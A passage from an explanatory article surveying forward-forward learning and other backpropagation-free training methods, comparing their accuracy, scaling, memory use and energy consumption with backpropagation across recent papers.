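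3. It turns the scores into probabilities and changes the layer's weights to make the correct class more probable. No gradient passes to any other layer.

These are the accuracies beside backpropagation's:

| Dataset and network | Spatial goodness | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG8 | 90.5% | 91.7% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG8 | 65.3% | 69.1% |
| ImageNet, VGG8 | 23.0% | 46.2% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 with four times the channels | 51.6% | not reported |

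Gong and colleagues describe this as the first successful use of forward-forward training on ImageNet. Their headline result of 51.58% is top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the network's first guess was right. They obtained it with a network about 16 times as large as the standard ResNet-18, which reaches about 70% with backpropagation. When they trained a smaller network with both methods, forward-forward learning classified half as many images correctly as backpropagation. The gap on CIFAR-10 was only one percentage point, so results on small images were a poor guide to the gap on ImageNet.

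### What a sum of squares misses

Jiang, Al-Hashimi and Xu (2026), in *Covariance-Aware Goodness for Scalable Forward-Forward Learning*, argue that goodness discards information about which patterns occur together. Suppose one channel responds to wheels and another to windows. In pictures of class A, both channels have activity 1 in the same half of the picture and 0 elsewhere. In class B, the wheel channel has activity 1 in one half and the window channel has activity 1 in the other. The usual goodness cannot distinguish the classes, because the mean square of each channel is 0.5 in both. Adding the two channels before squaring does distinguish them. In class A the result is 2² = 4 over half of the picture and 0 elsewhere, an average of 2, while in class B it is 1 everywhere.

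The method adds such combinations of channels, with learned weights, to the usual goodness. It measures both at two patch sizes and replaces the fixed random matrix with a learned one. A small correction between groups of layers adjusts the activities that one group passes to the next, and a final step combines all the layers' predictions.

They tested it on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, using a 16-layer network of the VGG type. The goodness with combinations and two patch sizes raised accuracy from 64.9% to 71.6%, and the correction between groups raised it to 73.0%. They then let gradients flow inside small blocks of layers, but not between blocks:

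| Training | Accuracy | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| Each layer alone | 73.0% | 10.2 GB |
| Blocks of two layers | 78.2% | 8.9 GB |
| Blocks of four layers | 84.0% | 8.7 GB |
| Backpropagation through the whole network | 87.6% | 16.8 GB |

With blocks of four layers, the network comes within 3.6 points of backpropagation while using about half the peak memory. But this hybrid gives up part of the original idea, because gradients now cross 12 of the 15 boundaries between the 16 layers. Within each block, the computer again has to store activities and know every operation exactly.

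Without the blocks, the method is 14.6 points behind. On CIFAR-100, Jiang and colleagues report 70.8% for their method and 70.2% for backpropagation, but the lead depends on a weak baseline, since another team's backpropagation network of the same type reached 73.2%.

### Chen's audit of synthetic and real data

In *Synthetic Benchmarks Overstate Forward-Forward Scaling*, Chen (2026) first built a strong forward-forward method, DTG-FF, so that a gap to backpropagation could not be blamed on a poor implementation. DTG-FF uses spatial goodness and gives each layer a learned temperature, a number that divides the goodness before the layer computes its class scores. It keeps normalisation out of the goodness calculation, and a final classifier combines features from several layers. Chen tested it on nine image datasets, including three of medical images. In May 2026, DTG-FF held the best forward-forward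 result on CIFAR-10, at 91.8%.

The fairest rival was a backpropagation network with the same seven convolutional layers, a classifier at every layer and the same training recipe. Chen compared the two methods on real photographs and on artificial problems. In the artificial ones, a "teacher" network assigns classes to made-up inputs, and the two methods train "student" networks to reproduce its answers. The table gives the accuracy of DTG-FF minus that of backpropagation, in percentage points:

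| Number of classes | Artificial problems | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.2 | |
| 10 | +0.8 | −2.4 |
| 50 | +2.0 | |
| 100 | | −5.9 |

As the number of classes grows, forward-forward learning looks better on the artificial problems but worse on photographs. Chen's explanation is that extra classes in an artificial problem only add outputs, whereas extra classes of photographs also resemble each other more. For example, CIFAR-100 has five kinds of tree.

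The same images also have labels that sort them into 20 broad groups, so this explanation can be tested. After 50 passes through the data, the gap was 8.0 points with 20 groups and 11.4 with 100 classes, which fits the explanation. But neither network had finished training. By 400 passes, the gap with 100 classes had shrunk to 5.9 points, a larger change than the 3.4-point difference between the two sets of labels.

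DTG-FF reached 49.4% accuracy on ImageNet-100. Chen compares this with 75.6% for a network trained without labels through backpropagation and then given a linear probe, and describes DTG-FF's result as a ceiling that tests on small images had hidden. The comparison is loose because the second network has a different and deeper design. Jiang and colleagues reached 73.0% on the same dataset with a forward-forward method, so the ceiling applies to DTG-FF and not to forward-forward learning in general. Their result still trails backpropagation, which supports Chen's main conclusion that success on small or artificial problems overstates how well forward-forward learning will scale.

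Chen interprets many of the improvements since 2022 as partial substitutes for the signal that backpropagation sends between layers. Labels at every layer, larger goodness vectors and classifiers that combine layers would all fit this interpretation. Chen adds that the experiments cannot prove it, because the two networks differed in their losses and classifiers as well as in whether gradients crossed layers.

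### Goodness as a statistical test

Most of these changes to the goodness came from trial and error. Giannitrapani and Frezza (2026), in *Gauge-Fixing the Forward-Forward Objective*, instead asked which number a layer should compute to decide whether an example is real. The statistically optimal choice is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the observed activities under real data divided by their probability under false data. If the activities for real and false data both follow Gaussian distributions around zero, each with equal spread in every direction, and differ only in that real data have a larger spread, then this ratio depends only on the sum of squared activities, and Hinton's goodness is the optimal test.

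Suppose a layer has 100 units, and each activity (before the layer cuts off negative values) has variance 2 for real examples and 1 for false ones. The average sum of squares is 200 for real examples and 100 for false ones. The formula puts the best threshold at

100 × log 2 / (1 − 1/2) ≈ 139

The trained networks they examined did not meet the conditions. Real images produced activities only 1.0 to 1.2 times as strong as those produced by false images, and the activities varied mainly along a few directions. This agrees with the finding by Jiang and colleagues that the relations between channels contain useful information.

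The analysis also shows that training can lower losses like SymBa just by enlarging the weights. Suppose a real example has a goodness one point higher than its false partner, with α = 1. The loss is log(1 + exp(−1)) = 0.31. If training doubles every weight, all the goodness values quadruple, the gap becomes 4 and the loss falls to 0.02, although the layer separates the examples no better than before. Dooms and colleagues had noticed this flaw, but it did not arise in their networks.

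Giannitrapani and Frezza remove the shortcut by "whitening" the activities before squaring, which means rescaling them so that false examples have the same spread in every direction. Doubling the weights then leaves the goodness unchanged. Across three datasets, three depths and several layer widths, whitening always improved a linear probe's accuracy, usually by 4 to 7 points, and closed between 16% and 61% of the gap to backpropagation. Hinton's original loss with a fixed threshold also kept the weights from growing but did not improve accuracy, so limiting the growth is not enough by itself. Even with whitening, the method stayed well behind backpropagation on every task.

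### Labels instead of false examples

The methods behind the ImageNet and ImageNet-100 results train each layer directly on class labels and use no false examples. They keep Hinton's squared activities and block gradients between layers, but otherwise they resemble local supervised learning, an older approach in which each layer has its own classifier. Their goodness no longer works as an energy function, because each layer learns to score the possible classes of a picture but not to judge whether the picture itself is plausible.

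A variant called self-contrastive forward-forward trains without labels, and a linear classifier then learns to predict the classes from its representations. Chen's comparison lists its accuracy as 80.75% on CIFAR-10 and 35.67% on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs. DTG-FF, which uses labels, reached 48.2% on Tiny ImageNet.

Brenig and Timofte (2023), in *A Study of Forward-Forward Algorithm for Self-Supervised Learning*, tested whether the original algorithm could learn useful representations from tasks that need no human labels. In one task, the program rotates an image by a multiple of 90 degrees and the network has to work out the angle. In another it cuts the image into four pieces, and the network has to recognise how they were shuffled. The program writes the proposed answer into the image, as Hinton did with digit labels. Afterwards the researchers froze the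 network and trained a linear classifier to recognise the original classes:

| Dataset and first task | Forward-forward | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, rotation | 76.3% | 96.8% |
| Handwritten digits, shuffled pieces | 51.2% | 96.4% |
| House numbers, rotation | 49.2% | 78.8% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation | 43.9% | 50.2% |

The forward-forward networks had learned the first task quite well, recognising the rotation of 98.6% of the digits, against 99.6% for backpropagation, but they retained little other information. For instance, every digit image has a black border, so a network can put the four pieces in order using the border alone.

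The missing backward pass only partly explains this weakness. When Brenig and Timofte used backpropagation but gave every layer its own goodness loss, accuracy after the rotation task on digits fell from 96.8% to 68.7%. A loss at each layer seems to encourage the network to discard information that does not help reduce that loss. Hinton's hybrid images gave much better representations. The experiments used four-layer networks and small images, so they are weak evidence about newer variants. The weakness is still serious for a world model, whose representations have to serve tasks that the training did not specify.

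### Language models of up to 124 million parameters

Wu, Liu and Chen (2026), in *The Price of Locality*, trained transformers on web text with backpropagation and with forward-forward learning. They also tried a third method, in which each layer has its own ordinary prediction loss and uses no goodness. The number of training tokens was about 20 times the number of parameters. The largest models were the size of the smallest GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. These are their perplexities, where lower is better:

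| Parameters | Backpropagation | Forward-forward | Separate loss for each layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 138 | 516 | 166 |
| 30 million | 48 | 275 | 64 |
| 51 million | 39 | 256 | 54 |
| 124 million | 28 | 258 | 42 |

Forward-forward learning started 3.7 times worse and ended 9.2 times worse. It stopped improving between 51 and 124 million parameters, although the larger model was trained on more than twice as much text. The separate prediction losses did far better, so blocking gradients between layers cannot explain all of the difference, and much of it must come from the goodness objective.

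Wu and colleagues propose two reasons why the method scales badly. The first is that all the layers learn at once, so each one trains on inputs that the layer below keeps changing, and its error stops falling at some level above the minimum. The second is a gradual collapse, in which the representations of different inputs become more and more alike in deeper layers, as do the corrections that the layers make to their weights. With backpropagation, inputs with different correct answers still produce different errors, which pass back through the network. The proofs of the second claim assume random, independent weights, which trained networks do not have.

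They also trained a 12-layer image network on CIFAR-10 with forward-forward losses and varied how far gradients could travel:

| How the 12 layers are grouped | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 12 blocks of one layer | 53.0% |
| 6 blocks of two | 58.1% |
| 3 blocks of four | 72.2% |
| One block of 12 | 78.7% |
| Ordinary backpropagation | 85.7% |

Letting gradients travel further recovered about 26 points. The last seven points must have another cause, such as the goodness loss, because gradients already reached every layer in the single block. The researchers found that the error signals in a layer covered an effective number of about 2 independent directions when every layer learned alone and 32 with backpropagation. In a smaller network, they spread the forward-forward updates evenly over all directions, which raised accuracy from 47.4% to 57.7%, still 21 points below backpropagation. The lack of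 variety in the updates therefore explains only part of the gap.

### Memory, speed and electricity

Forward-forward learning should save memory because a layer can discard its activities as soon as it has updated its weights. Jiang and colleagues measured a saving, but about 1.2 GB of it came from replacing the large final layers of the standard VGG-16, which cut the number of parameters from 135 million to between 30 and 35 million. Because their program held the goodness calculations for all 16 layers at once, training each layer alone needed more memory than training them in blocks of four.

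Chen asked whether the saving survives a comparison with the standard ways of economising on memory. One of these, gradient accumulation, splits a batch of 128 images into two halves. The computer runs both passes on the first half, clears the activities, does the same with the second half, and then updates the weights once with the combined gradient. On a laptop graphics processor with 8 GB of memory, training an 11-layer network gave these results:

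| Method | Peak memory | Images per second |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, 128 images at once | 8.18 GB | 14 |
| Backpropagation, two halves | 4.18 GB | 157 |
| Backpropagation, four quarters | 2.19 GB | 157 |
| Backpropagation, recomputing some activities | 6.35 GB | 92 |
| DTG-FF, 128 images at once | 7.90 GB | 138 |

The first method was so slow because the data no longer fit on the processor. DTG-FF fixes that, but so does gradient accumulation, which uses 47% less memory than DTG-FF and runs 14% faster. DTG-FF could presumably split its batches too, so the table does not show which method can run in the least memory. It does undermine the argument that training such a network on a small machine requires forward-forward learning.

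Layers that learn independently could also run on separate processors. Jiang and colleagues calculate a theoretical speedup of up to 5.2 times with one processor per layer, or 1.9 times with four blocks. On a single processor, their method was about as fast as backpropagation. Chen measured a 9% gain in speed on a small network.

In *Beyond Backpropagation*, Spyra (2025) compared the energy use of forward-forward learning and backpropagation by training fully connected networks on an Nvidia A100 graphics processor and reading the power consumption from the hardware. Spyra tuned the settings for both methods and stopped training when results no longer improved. On handwritten digits, a network with four layers of 2,000 units reached 98.4% accuracy with both methods, but forward-forward learning took 510 seconds and used 14.3 watt-hours, compared with 126 seconds and 4.2 watt-hours for backpropagation.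 Across all the tests, forward-forward learning used 3 to 10 times as much energy, took 4 to 13 times as long, and used slightly more peak memory. It needed more passes through the data and left the processor idle more often.

A later variant, Mono-Forward, did use up to 41% less electricity than backpropagation and was slightly more accurate, but on networks with only two or three hidden layers. Each layer multiplies its activities by a learned matrix to get one score per class. The layers train on the labels one after another, without false examples.

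All of these measurements come from digital processors, which are very good at the large matrix multiplications that backpropagation requires. Hinton's argument about power concerned cheap analogue chips, so the results do not rule out a power saving on other hardware.

### Other alternatives to backpropagation

Direct feedback alignment computes the error at the network's output and sends it straight to every layer through a fixed random matrix, so the layers don't have to wait for one another. It works less well in deep networks. In a 32-layer network on CIFAR-100, it reached 15.2% accuracy when all the layers learned in parallel, against 68.0% for backpropagation. In *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training*, Lin, Fan and colleagues (2026) replaced each random matrix with a small network that learns to predict the answer from that layer's activities,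 and used the small network's slope to translate the error. This raised accuracy to 50.5%. On the shallower AlexNet, their method matched backpropagation, with 61.7% against 61.3%.

Predictive coding and equilibrium propagation are closer to LeCun's approach, because both minimise an energy. In predictive coding, each layer predicts the activity of a neighbouring layer, and the network adjusts its activities to reduce the total prediction error before it changes any weights. In equilibrium propagation, the network settles into a low-energy state, is nudged towards the right answer and settles again. Each weight then changes according to the difference between the two states, much as in a Boltzmann machine. Qin and Huang (2026) report in *Backpropagation-Free Trunk Training via the Split Forward Gradients* that both methods match backpropagation on shallow networks, but that the repeated settling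 adds computation to every training step.

Qin and Huang work on a different method, forward gradients, which computes how fast the loss changes when all the weights move in a random direction, then multiplies the direction by that rate to estimate the gradient. Suppose the true gradient for two weights is (3, 4) and the random direction is (1, −1). The loss changes at a rate of 3 − 4 = −1, so the estimate is (−1, 1). This is far from the true gradient, but the direction (1, 1) gives (7, 7), and the two estimates average to exactly (3, 4). With millions of weights, each estimate becomes extremely noisy.

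They reduced the noise by computing the exact gradient for the output layer, which held 80% of the parameters in their language model, and estimating only the rest. At normal step sizes, the remaining noise still made training the lower layers worse than leaving them at their random starting weights. With much smaller steps, a model with 16 million parameters reached a perplexity of 387 on Wikipedia text, compared with 668 when the lower layers stayed random and 150 with backpropagation. The method used 35% less memory than backpropagation, but each step took 3.2 times as long.
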